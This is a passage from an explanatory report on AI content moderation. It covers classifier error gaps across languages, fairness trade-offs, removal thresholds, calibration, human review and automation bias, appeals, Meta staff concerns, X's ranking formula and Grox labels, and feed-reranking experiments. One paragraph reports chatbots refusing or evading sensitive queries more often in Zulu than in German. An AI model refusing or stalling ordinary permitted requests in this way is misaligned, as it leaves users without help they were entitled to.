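Other tests have found smaller gaps. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), GPT-4o-mini was 98.7 percent accurate on simple test sentences in English and 93.3 percent accurate in Tamil, though its error rate was still about five times as high in Tamil.

Real posts are much harder to classify. Tonneau and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and older classifiers on tweets in eight languages that trained native speakers had labelled. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a large number of harmless ones. Performance was especially poor in non-European languages, but it was also worse in English than in several other European languages, so a shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation.

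The earlier HateDay study by Tonneau and colleagues measured this for older models using average precision, which summarises precision at every level of recall. The best models averaged 23.1 percent in five European languages and 9.3 percent in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But the figure for English was 10.1 percent, about the same as for Arabic. Average precision also tends to be lower where hate is rarer, which may explain some of the difference between languages.

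Small samples can create gaps too. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a classifier had a true error rate of 10 percent in each of ten languages, and each test set had 100 posts, the highest and lowest measured error rates would differ by about 9 percentage points on average through chance alone.

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, tested how chatbots respond to users by sending 1,118 sensitive queries in 13 languages to 15 models. The models gave evasive or partial answers to 14.3 percent of queries in German and 24.9 percent in Zulu. German had the highest rate of outright refusals, at 13.3 percent, but refusals and evasive or partial answers together were still more common in Zulu (33.8 percent against 27.6). This suggests that the models are more cautious in languages they handle less well. The study didn't test moderation of platform posts, so it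 doesn't show that the models would wrongly flag more posts in Zulu.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a platform that wants to treat groups equally has to decide what should be equal. HateDay found that 1.7 percent of tweets from India were hateful, compared with 0.2 percent from Kenya. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent in both countries:

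| Per 100,000 posts | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 1,700 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 1,360 | 160 |
| Wrongful flags | 983 | 998 |
| Precision | 58% | 14% |

The error rates are identical, yet most flags are right in India and about six in seven are wrong in Kenya. The reason is arithmetic:

correct flags / wrongful flags = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × (recall / false positive rate)

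When base rates differ, a classifier that makes any wrongful flags can have equal precision across groups only if its recall or false positive rate differs. With a false positive rate of 1 percent in both countries, precision in Kenya could not exceed 17 percent even if the classifier caught every hateful post. For precision in India to match that figure, recall there would have to fall to about 12 percent.

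A platform that equalises false positive rates gives everyone who follows the rules the same risk of a wrongful flag, whatever the amount of hate posted in their country. But users and reviewers in Kenya would have good reason to distrust a flag. Equalising precision instead would make a flag equally strong evidence everywhere, which is attractive if flags lead to penalties. However, to reach 58 percent precision in Kenya without losing recall, the platform would need to cut the false positive rate there to about 0.12 percent. Raising the threshold would reduce false positives, but the classifier would also miss more hate, leaving Kenyans less protected than Indians.

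The better choice depends on what a flag does. If it only sends a post to a reviewer, low precision mainly wastes staff time, and the platform can aim for equal recall across groups. If it removes the post automatically, the platform should require a minimum precision for every group, then report how much recall and false positive rates still differ. In both cases, the platform needs accurate reference labels. If annotators wrongly label ordinary speech in a dialect as hateful, that dialect's base rate of hate speech will look too high and the classifier's wrongful flags will look correct.

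### Remedies

Adding exceptions to the policy helps some models. When Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its average violation score fell by 0.06 for derogatory uses as well as by 0.13 for reclaimed ones, so a platform would also miss more abuse. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved the results for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened them for Llama 3.1.

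Giving a model a definition of hate speech can also make it miss more hate speech against groups the definition leaves out. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, giving Hy4 a definition that did not mention immigration status raised its excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. The definition listed sex as a protected characteristic, but it did not close the models' gap for women. A platform should rerun its group tests whenever it edits its list of protected characteristics.

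More context should help when a post's meaning depends on the speaker or the conversation. Showing the classifier the post above a reply can reveal that the reply is quoting it. Information about the author could help with reclaimed slurs, but platforms often don't know a user's race or sexuality, and guessing would invade people's privacy. Users could also claim an identity to get away with abuse.

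Training a model on group members' labels has had limited success. Chance and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained this way still struggled to distinguish different uses of slurs. They suspect the cause is disagreement among group members, so a platform that uses this approach should recruit many members to label posts.

Assigning reviewers by language has better support, though it comes from a simulation. Tonneau and colleagues found that older classifiers, despite their poor precision, placed about half of hateful tweets in the top 3.2 percent of scores, so reviewers who started with the highest-scoring tweets could find much of the hate. With the numbers of moderators the platform had reported, reviewing tweets in this order would have meaningfully reduced people's exposure to hate in English, French and German, but would have barely reduced it in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.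 A large reduction would have required about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic. The method also depends on a classifier that can rank posts. Where it can't, as with the Hindi sentences, reviewers would have to rely on user reports and random samples.

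## Setting thresholds, human review and appeals

A platform has to decide how likely a violation must be before it acts, even if it knows its classifier's error rates for every group and language. That threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Putting a price on each error

Suppose a classifier gives a post a probability *p* of breaking the rule. If the platform removes the post, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the mistake costs *W*, the price of a wrongful flag. If it leaves the post up, it is wrong with probability *p*, at a cost of *M*, the price of a missed violation. Removal has the lower expected cost when:

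(1 − p) × W < p × M

which rearranges to:

p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for removing a post is a 4 / (4 + 1), or 80 percent, probability that it violates the rules. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, as it might be for credible threats, the threshold is 10 percent. Each action needs its own threshold, because the harm done by a mistake and the harm prevented are both smaller for downranking than for deletion.

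A platform that removes posts at a threshold of 80 percent is treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a missed violation, even if it has never discussed how to weigh the two. The weighting also depends on whose harm is counted. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) based the cost of a moderation mistake on the customers a business would lose. This leaves out most of the harm to a user whose post is wrongly removed, unless that user also leaves.

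### Calibration

The rule works only if the classifier's scores are real probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the posts it scores at 80 percent do break the rule. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups decisions by the model's confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the share of decisions that were right, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of posts:

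| Average confidence | Posts | Decisions that were right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | 200 | 60% | 15 points |
| 95% | 700 | 85% | 10 points |

Here the error is (0.1 × 5) + (0.2 × 15) + (0.7 × 10), or 10.5 points. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this type of error for nine models that screen chatbot conversations. Every model's average error was above 11 points, and the models tended to be overconfident.

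*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, with errors from 13 to 37 points. An average can hide much larger errors on harmless texts, which make up most of what a platform hosts. Llama 3.1 8B was off by only 3 points on harmful texts but by 73 on harmless ones.

Temperature scaling can correct much of this overconfidence. It converts each score to log-odds, divides by a single number chosen using labelled posts, and converts the result back to a probability. The best divisor ranged from 2.7 for one of Hu's models to 9.0 for another, so a score of 99 percent would become 85 percent for the first and 62 percent for the second. Scaling cut the calibration error to between a third and a sixth of its original size.

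Scores calibrated on a test set like Hu's would still be far too high on a real platform. On a set that is half violations, a score of 80 percent means the odds are four to one that a post breaks the rule. If only 1 percent of a platform's posts break the rule, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the same score means a probability of about 4 percent. The platform has to calibrate its classifier on a random sample of its own posts, or on a sample weighted to match them.

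Asking a model how sure it is can give a misleading probability. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to state confidence near the top of the scale regardless of how well they perform. The models contain well-calibrated information about whether they are right, but their stated confidence follows a nearly unrelated internal signal.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about twice as bad as random guessing with honest confidence (0.1875). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

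Hu's results are more favourable to stated confidence, which was better calibrated for all six models than the uncorrected probability the model assigned to its answer. But that probability was better at separating right decisions from wrong ones. This matters more for choosing what people should review, because rescaling can lower scores that are all too high but can't put them in a better order.

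### When violations are rare

Suppose 10,000 posts contain 100 violations. A classifier with 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate correctly flags 80 violations and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 permitted posts. Its precision is 80 / 575, or about 14 percent.

Deleting all 575 posts is better than deleting none only if a missed violation does more than about 6.2 times as much harm as a wrongful deletion (495 / 80). To reach 90 percent precision with the same recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about nine of the 9,900 permitted posts. Its flags are still useful for choosing which posts people should review, because about one in seven flagged posts is a violation, compared with one in 100 posts chosen at random.

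Hu also calculated which of the six models would have the lowest weighted error at different base rates. When 5 percent of content is harmful and both kinds of error count equally, the best is OLMo 2 7B, which missed 54 percent of harmful texts but flagged fewer harmless ones than the others. Hu's error rates imply that flagging nothing would produce fewer than half as many errors as using OLMo 2 7B. If violations are rare and both kinds of error count equally, a platform using any of these models would need a much higher threshold than the default.

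### Which posts people should review

Human review is a third option, and the same arithmetic shows when to use it. Suppose a wrongful removal carries a loss of 8, a missed violation 2, and a review 0.5, and reviewers are always right. If *p* is the probability that a post violates the rules, leaving it up has an expected loss of 2*p*, which is greater than the loss from a review when *p* is above 25 percent. Removing it has an expected loss of 8(1 − *p*), which is greater than the loss from a review when *p* is below about 94 percent. The platform should send posts between those two thresholds to reviewers.

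*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a TikTok labelling system with two confidence thresholds. Its labels are used to train other models and measure how often problems occur, not to remove videos. The system accepts the model's label when confidence is high either way, and a person labels the videos in between. If the person's label differs from the model's, a second person decides. The researchers looked for the thresholds that automated the most work without lowering quality below that of human labelling. This reduced human work by 27 percent for sexually suggestive videos and by 85 percent for misleading promotions.

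Sending uncertain cases to people can help even when the model is more accurate overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and crowd workers check 1,918 factual sentences. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, and the workers' majority vote was right 80.6 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using the workers' answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The researchers chose the cut-off on the same sentences, so this figure may slightly overstate the gain.

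The benefit of setting aside low-confidence texts depends on how well a model's confidence predicts its mistakes. When Hu set aside the half of the texts on which each model was least confident, Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17 to 8 percent, but OLMo's was still 25 percent.

Reviews also cost money. Bachar and colleagues tested ways to find GPT-4o-mini's mistakes among about 900 moderation decisions, 150 of which were wrong. The best single measure of confidence sent 331 decisions to human reviewers. A predictor that combined several measures, including stated confidence and whether the model said the evidence or the policy was unclear, sent 148. The paper's figures imply that each method caught about 100 mistakes.

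At the paper's prices, a review cost 64 percent as much as a mistake. The 148 reviews therefore cost about as much as the mistakes they prevented, and the 331 reviews cost about twice as much. The paper reports larger savings because its formula counts each prevented mistake twice. If the price of a mistake included the harm to users, more reviews would be worthwhile.

When mistakes would do more harm, people should review posts across a wider range of scores. In the earlier example, if a wrongful removal did 16 units of harm instead of 8, perhaps because the post was a news report about a war, the upper threshold would rise from 94 to 97 percent. If a post was spreading quickly, a missed violation would do more harm, so the lower threshold would fall.

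Disagreement between models is another reason to involve a person, since Nakamura and colleagues found that specialists also disagreed more about texts that divided the models. But a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Chen and colleagues found that a second or third model often just repeated the first one's label. TikTok therefore doesn't let models form a majority against a person. A platform that adds a second model should probably choose one from another developer.

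Finally, people need to check a random sample of confident decisions, because none of the other methods will find mistakes that the models agree on and are confident about. TikTok checks automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human labels. If a platform checks 500 randomly chosen confident decisions and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 0.6 percent, which could still mean almost 60,000 mistakes in 10 million decisions.

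The sample should be large enough to compare error rates across languages. In a test of TikTok's most advanced labeller on sexually suggestive videos, the false positive rate was 8.6 percent overall but 13.2 percent in the weakest of the five largest language groups.

### Reviewers who defer to the model

Human review does little good if reviewers accept the model's label without checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. Suppose reviewers of the 575 flagged posts confirm all 80 violations but also accept 30 percent of the wrongful flags. The platform would wrongly remove about 149 posts, nearly two-thirds of all the posts it removed after human review.

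In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Workers who saw a model's suggestions were no faster than those who didn't, but they felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the suggestions. The model's measured performance was significantly higher when evaluated against these labels. A platform will therefore overestimate its classifier's accuracy if its reference labels come from reviewers who saw the classifier's label.

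In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company emissions tables. People who viewed AI favourably missed more of its mistakes, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. Participants also rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct one. A moderation tool that requires a written justification only when reviewers overrule the model may similarly discourage them from overruling it. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling mistakes but only 31 percent of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules. Errors of the second kind are more like the ones that matter in moderation.

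Trained moderators may defer less to automated suggestions than crowd workers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies of experts doing their usual work. But *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research in which moderators relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions, and notes that heavy workloads impair their attention.

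Reviewers' decisions also depend on what the AI shows them. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, showing people the AI's label, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only the evidence the AI had found raised the combined accuracy from 89.3 to 91.3 percent, but the benefit disappeared as people gained practice. The paper also cites earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make a decision before seeing it. A moderation platform could have reviewers decide before they see the AI's label, and could measure how often they defer to the AI by occasionally showing them labels known to be wrong.

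### Appeals

Appeals let users get mistakes reversed, and European Union law requires platforms to offer them. They also help platforms find their classifiers' errors. TikTok, for example, trains its models on labels corrected on appeal. But few users appeal, and those who do are not typical users.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, users appeal 500 of the removals, and 200 appeals succeed. The successful appeals are 2 percent of all removals and 40 percent of appeals, but neither figure is the true error rate. To estimate that rate, the platform can have people review a random sample of 300 removals that nobody appealed. If 30 of those were wrong, there are probably about 950 mistakes among the 9,500 unappealed removals. Adding the 200 mistakes found on appeal gives an error rate of about 11.5 percent.

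Appeals can distort comparisons between groups. If the classifier wrongly removes 1,000 posts in English and 1,000 in Tamil, but users appeal 20 percent of the English removals and only 5 percent of the Tamil ones, successful appeals could make the English errors look four times as common. Training data built from those corrections would also contain four times as many English examples. Missed violations rarely appear in appeals, because people don't complain when the platform leaves their own posts up. If the same model decides the appeal, it may repeat its mistake, and the platform would then record the original removal as correct.

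How users judge automated decisions probably affects who appeals. Beck and colleagues review research in which people distrusted decisions because an algorithm had made them, and grew more averse to algorithms after seeing one make a mistake, even if it outperformed people overall. Explanations may instead increase trust. Jain and colleagues cite a study of disinformation detection in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. A fluent explanation of a wrongful removal might therefore discourage an appeal, though neither finding comes from people whose own posts a platform had removed.

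Meta's AI support assistant now helps people see why it took down their posts and how to appeal. Meta reports that most people who gave feedback on the assistant had a positive experience. However, that feedback also covers tasks such as resetting passwords, and the people who gave it may not be typical of those whose posts Meta removed.

### Monitoring after changes

A platform should keep a fixed test set of labelled posts and rerun it whenever the model, prompt or policy changes. It should compare individual labels as well as overall accuracy, in case a new version's mistakes are concentrated on one topic or in one language. When the policy changes, experts have to relabel the affected posts before the test is rerun. At TikTok, labelling guidelines often change every month.

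Even trivial prompt edits need testing. Hu's prompt offered two lettered options, one for flagging a text and one for passing it. Swapping the letters reversed a model's tendency to flag too much or too little in four of 12 tests. A new model also needs a new threshold, because the same score can correspond to a different probability. If a platform keeps the old threshold, its moderation may become stricter or more lenient without anyone deciding that it should.

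A fixed test set can't show how the classifier handles new slang or a new event, so the platform also needs fresh random samples. People's labelling can change too, and the platform can check this by having current reviewers relabel old posts without seeing the original labels. Together, these checks help identify the cause of drift, a gradual or sudden change in measured performance:

| What changed | Classifier's labels on the fixed set | Reviewers' new labels on old posts | Measured errors on new posts |
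|---|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt | Change | Stay the same | May rise or fall |
| What users post | Stay the same | Stay the same | Often rise |
| How reviewers label | Stay the same | Change | May appear to rise or fall |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) includes examples of real and apparent changes. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. In the same period, the estimated share of Instagram views going to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributes this rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. Meta is starting to use AI for these measurements, so it will need to run the old and new methods on the same posts to keep its figures comparable.

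An error rate also depends on its denominator. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the content people posted. This is a share of all posts, not of removals, so if Meta removed 0.2 percent of posts in total, nearly half of its removals could have been wrong.

### Warnings from Meta's staff

In November 2026, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that "skeleton teams" were doing much of the remaining human work. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) relays their claim that layoffs cut some teams by half or two-thirds. Harrison Dupré, describing the same *Guardian* article, instead writes that some teams had half or two-thirds of their staff left. One employee tried to contact certain teams and found that they no longer existed.

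The employees said that the AI systems missed nuance and removed legitimate posts, and that users now had more trouble getting these mistakes corrected. One said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to reach anybody who could help with a complicated case. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a similar complaint made to the *Financial Times* by an insider who thought there was too little oversight.

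The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com. These counts probably depend on which cases the group hears about, just as appeals depend on who complains, so part of the increase may reflect more reporting.

Meta replied that the newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average, and that users can appeal. Wallace reports that Meta blamed errors each time its systems restricted political accounts during the autumn election campaigns.

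Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose human reviewers used to make 100 mistakes and appeals corrected half of them, leaving 50. If the AI makes 87 mistakes but appeals correct only 30 percent, about 61 remain. Neither the employees' anecdotes nor Meta's average is enough to tell whether corrections have fallen that far.

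## Using classifier scores to rank posts

A platform needs a threshold to decide whether to remove a post, but not to rank one. It can put a classifier's score directly into the calculation that orders people's feeds. A small change in the score then moves the post up or down, even if the post is far from breaking a rule.

### From scores to positions

A ranking system usually starts by predicting how likely a viewer is to take each of several actions, such as liking a post or replying to it. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results to get a figure for predicted engagement. The platform can then add the scores of classifiers that detect something it wants to promote, and subtract the scores of those that detect something it wants people to see less of. With a single classifier for toxicity, the formula is:

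ranking score = predicted engagement − (toxicity weight × toxicity score)

Suppose posts A and B both have predicted engagement of 0.50, and the toxicity weight is 0.2. If the model gives A a toxicity score of 0.3 and B a score of 0.5, their ranking scores are:

A: 0.50 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.44

B: 0.50 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.40

Every post with a score between 0.40 and 0.44 now ranks above B but below A. If 1,000 other posts had scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.45, A would rank about 23rd and B about 113th. Someone who looked at the first 35 posts would see A but not B. No score crossed a threshold, B stayed online, and nobody notified its author.

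Some classifier errors matter less in ranking than in removal. If a model rates every post 0.1 too high, the order stays the same, but a fixed removal threshold would catch more permitted posts. If the model rates only posts in one dialect 0.2 too high, and toxicity has a weight of 0.2 in the ranking score, each of those posts loses 0.04, enough to erase a 0.04 lead over another post. A test of removal decisions could miss this error, because a post scored 0.5 instead of 0.3 is still below a removal threshold of 0.8. To find the problem, a platform can compare average toxicity scores for groups of posts that experts consider equally toxic, multiply the gap by the toxicity weight, and count how many posts have ranking scores within that distance of each other.

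Yue's results for news comments suggest how large the effect could be. If a platform treated each of Claude Haiku 5.5's flags as a toxicity score of 1 and used a weight of 0.2, harmless comments without "you" or a related word would lose an average of 0.02 from their ranking scores, and those with four or more such words would lose an average of 0.10. Comments by people who argued directly with each other would become less visible, even if the platform never removed any.

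Models that reason before answering give all-or-nothing scores, so a borderline post's ranking score can change sharply between runs. If the post scores 0.05 on one run and 0.95 on the next, its ranking score falls by 0.18. Averaging several runs helps here too.

### X's ranking formula

X published code for its main feed, For You, in January, May and August 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes the January documentation, which claimed that X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model would instead learn from each user's history what they were likely to find relevant.

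xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation for the May release, describes the model, Phoenix, as a transformer, the kind of neural network used in LLMs, with a design adapted from Grok-1, an earlier xAI language model. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, explains that Phoenix works from people's past actions and from numerical codes that stand for users, posts and authors, so it has no information about a post's subject. It estimates the probability that a particular viewer will like a post, reply to it, report it, mute its author and so on.

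The claim to have eliminated manual choices is too strong, because engineers still decide how much each prediction counts. Bessi found that the system adds up 22 predicted actions, each multiplied by a weight that engineers could change, and had expected a learned model to set the weights instead. Engineers also choose which information the system collects before it ranks posts, such as the overlap between the people the viewer follows and those the author follows.

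The August release included the weights themselves. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reproduces a TechCrunch report that the release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of that code, counts about 60 predictions. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. For a viewer with the following invented probabilities, those three actions would contribute:

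| Action | Weight | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | +0.050 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | +0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | +0.103 |

The formula uses the predicted chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their negative weight has to be large to have any effect. Even so, if the predicted chance of a report rose from 0.02 to 0.1 percent, the total would fall to −0.084. X's code rescales negative totals into a narrow range just above zero, so these posts rank below every post with a positive total.

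A prediction that a user will report a post is similar to a toxicity score, but it isn't based on a written policy. If people on one political side often report posts by the other side, Phoenix could learn to keep those posts away from them, even when the posts break no rule. Reporting habits would then affect which of the other side's arguments people see.

Several multipliers then adjust the summed score. A post from an account that the viewer doesn't follow keeps 75 percent of its score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent, and a third keeps about 44 percent. These multipliers don't depend on a post's content, but they affect how much a given penalty matters, because a smaller further reduction can push a post out of view once it has already lost a quarter of its score.

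X also changes the weights often. Mick, who uses Claude to read each release, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight for "not interested" fell from −43.2 in August to −55.72 around the start of December, while the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. In October, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Each such change can alter what millions of people see, even if the platform's rules stay the same.

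### Grox and its labels

A separate service called Grox, which first appeared in the May release, analyzes the content of posts. It uses language models to sort posts into topics, detect spam and enforce policies. It can also transcribe the audio in videos, so its classifiers can use what people say in them.

Aras's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* lists what Grox records about a post, including a description, topic categories, a quality score, a score related to minors and a "slop" score. Slop is a common term for low-quality content, especially if AI made it. Grox also rates replies from 0 to 3, taking into account the conversation around them. What counts as quality or slop depends on the prompts that Grox gives the language model, which X did not include in the May or August code.

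The May code also doesn't show how X uses the quality, slop and reply scores. Grox saves them, but Aras could not trace them to a final use in the feed. They might raise or lower a post's position, determine which replies appear first, or serve only for measurement. The May release therefore doesn't show whether a language model ranks posts on X by quality.

Some other labels have a clearer role in X's visibility rules, which apply after ranking and can allow a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found 26 additional checks for posts by authors the viewer doesn't follow. Some of these rely on spam classifiers that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, which also produces more false positives. A wrongly labelled post can therefore disappear from strangers' feeds while the author's followers still see it, so the author wouldn't discover the problem by asking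 followers whether the post is visible. Mick reports that a post labelled as an insult aimed at a person never reaches the For You feed of anyone who doesn't follow its author.

Safety labels can also affect a post's position through advertising. X avoids placing advertisements beside posts that its safety labels mark as risky. Bessi infers from the code that Grox almost certainly supplies these labels. One version of the system, which was the default by August, moves ordinary posts after ranking to make enough suitable places for advertisements. A post that quotes another receives the worse of the two posts' risk ratings. If someone quotes a hateful post to condemn it, the system may therefore move their post because of the hateful post's rating.

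The clearest link between a language model's label and a ranking score came in late November, when X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Grok applies these labels as part of a spam check. For posts with the reply label, X says, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." According to Mick, the system now looks up these labels for the top 200 candidate posts each time it builds a feed. The last switch, inside the ranking step, isn't in the public code, but Mick thinks it is probably on because looking up the labels would otherwise be pointless.

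If the switch is on, the label can remove most of a post's score. When two people follow each other, a predicted reply to one of their original posts has a weight of 20. Suppose a viewer has a 20 percent chance of liking such a post and a 5 percent chance of replying. The like contributes about 0.14 and the reply 1.00. The label removes the reply's contribution, so the post loses nearly nine-tenths of its score. People often disagree on judgements such as whether "What does everyone think of the new tax?" is a sincere question or bait for replies.

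X users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can now download a file from a settings page called "Under the Hood" that shows whether X applied any labels to their account or posts. This is more than most authors learn about downranking, but the file doesn't show how many places a post dropped in the ranking or who would otherwise have seen it.

### Experiments on real feeds

A feed's code can reveal how the feed works, but not how it affects people. Researchers can study those effects without the platform's cooperation by using a browser extension. The extension intercepts the posts the platform sends, has a server score them, and displays them in a new order.

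Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used this method on X to move down posts judged polarising. Their treatment lasted ten days and reduced polarisation by 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite this result as background to their own larger and longer experiment.

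They recruited Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and analysed 9,386 of them. From September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election, a control group saw the platforms' normal rankings. The others received one of five alternatives, each given to about 1,400 people:

| Alternative | Change to the feed | Basis for choosing posts |
|---|---|---|
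| Uprank Bridging | Moves constructive posts and comments up | Perspective scores for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves hostile ones down | The same scores, minus scores for insults, identity attacks, moral outrage and alienation |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with surprising ones, such as liberals taking a conservative position | GPT-4o |
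| Diverse Approval | Replaces political and social posts with ones that both parties' supporters would value | An LLM's estimate of what average Republicans and Democrats would think |
| Add News | Inserts news on topics that interest the user | A list of 95 credible outlets with varied politics |

Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties' supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. If the index follows a bell curve, that would move an average person in the control group from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term increase in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the effect reversed about two and a half years of that trend. Both the percentile and the comparison with the trend are accurate,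 but the comparison makes a small effect sound larger.

The alternative rankings barely changed how long people spent on the platforms. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. But participants reported slightly worse experiences. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

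The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes, and testing that many makes a fluke more likely. Three significant results out of ten would still be surprising if the alternatives had no effect. More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but the final survey received only 3,739 responses. The people who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed, which makes it less likely that dropouts produced the result.

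Six months of treatment produced no larger effect than Piccardi and colleagues found in ten days. The effect may level off quickly, or the two experiments may differ too much to compare. Participants also kept seeing the normal feed on their phones, which would have diluted the effect. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because authors would then have a reason to write posts that it favours. Mick's advice to people who want more reach on X illustrates that authors do respond to ranking rules. But they might learn to get better scores from the classifier without becoming less hostile.

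### Whether classifier errors could explain the results

Stray and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so classifier mistakes could not create a difference between the groups if reranking had no effect. But they could change what the experiment tested. If a classifier often picked the wrong posts at random, the treatment would be weaker than intended, and a more accurate classifier might reduce hostility further. This could be why the effects were small in both experiments.

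Systematic mistakes would be more troubling. If a toxicity classifier gave one party's posts higher scores than equally hostile posts by the other, the ranking would hide more of the first party's posts. People might then become less hostile because they saw less from one side rather than because they saw less abuse, and the survey results alone could not show which was the cause.

Chance and colleagues found that Perspective in effect scores some reclaimed slurs as if outsiders had used them, so the downranking alternative may have moved some friendly posts down. Diverse Approval has a different weakness, because it depends on a model's picture of an average Republican and an average Democrat. If that model relied on parties' reputations as rigidly as the models in the Austrian immigration experiment did, it might misjudge what actual voters value.

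The pooled result doesn't depend on any one classifier, since the five alternatives used different ones. Only two significantly reduced polarisation individually: Add News, and the version that promoted bridging posts and moved toxic ones down. Add News relied mainly on outside ratings of news outlets rather than a model's ratings of each post's tone, so errors in judging toxicity can't explain its effect. The bridging alternative without downranking had no significant effect, but this doesn't show that downranking made the difference. With about 1,400 people in each group, one version's effect could be significant and the other's not, even if their true effects were similar.

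The researchers could check for a systematic political lean by asking experts to label a sample of the posts that each ranking moved, then comparing how far equally hostile posts from the left and right fell. They recorded 196 million items from participants' feeds, which would provide plenty of posts to sample.

Accuracy matters more when a study uses classifier scores to measure its result than when it uses them to create its treatment. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Epstein and colleagues asked 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. They scored the posts in each person's For You feed and in the feed of accounts the person followed. The For You algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values. If the scoring mistook an angry tone for a conflict of values, and For You contained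 more angry posts, the error would exaggerate this finding.

Another possible explanation for the comparison's result is that For You includes posts by strangers. People tend to follow accounts they agree with, so strangers' posts might conflict with a user's values more often even if X picked them at random. The same group has built an extension that reorders a feed by the values a user states. Epstein warns that its feeds could do little more than echo personal tastes.

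### Engagement as a neutral baseline

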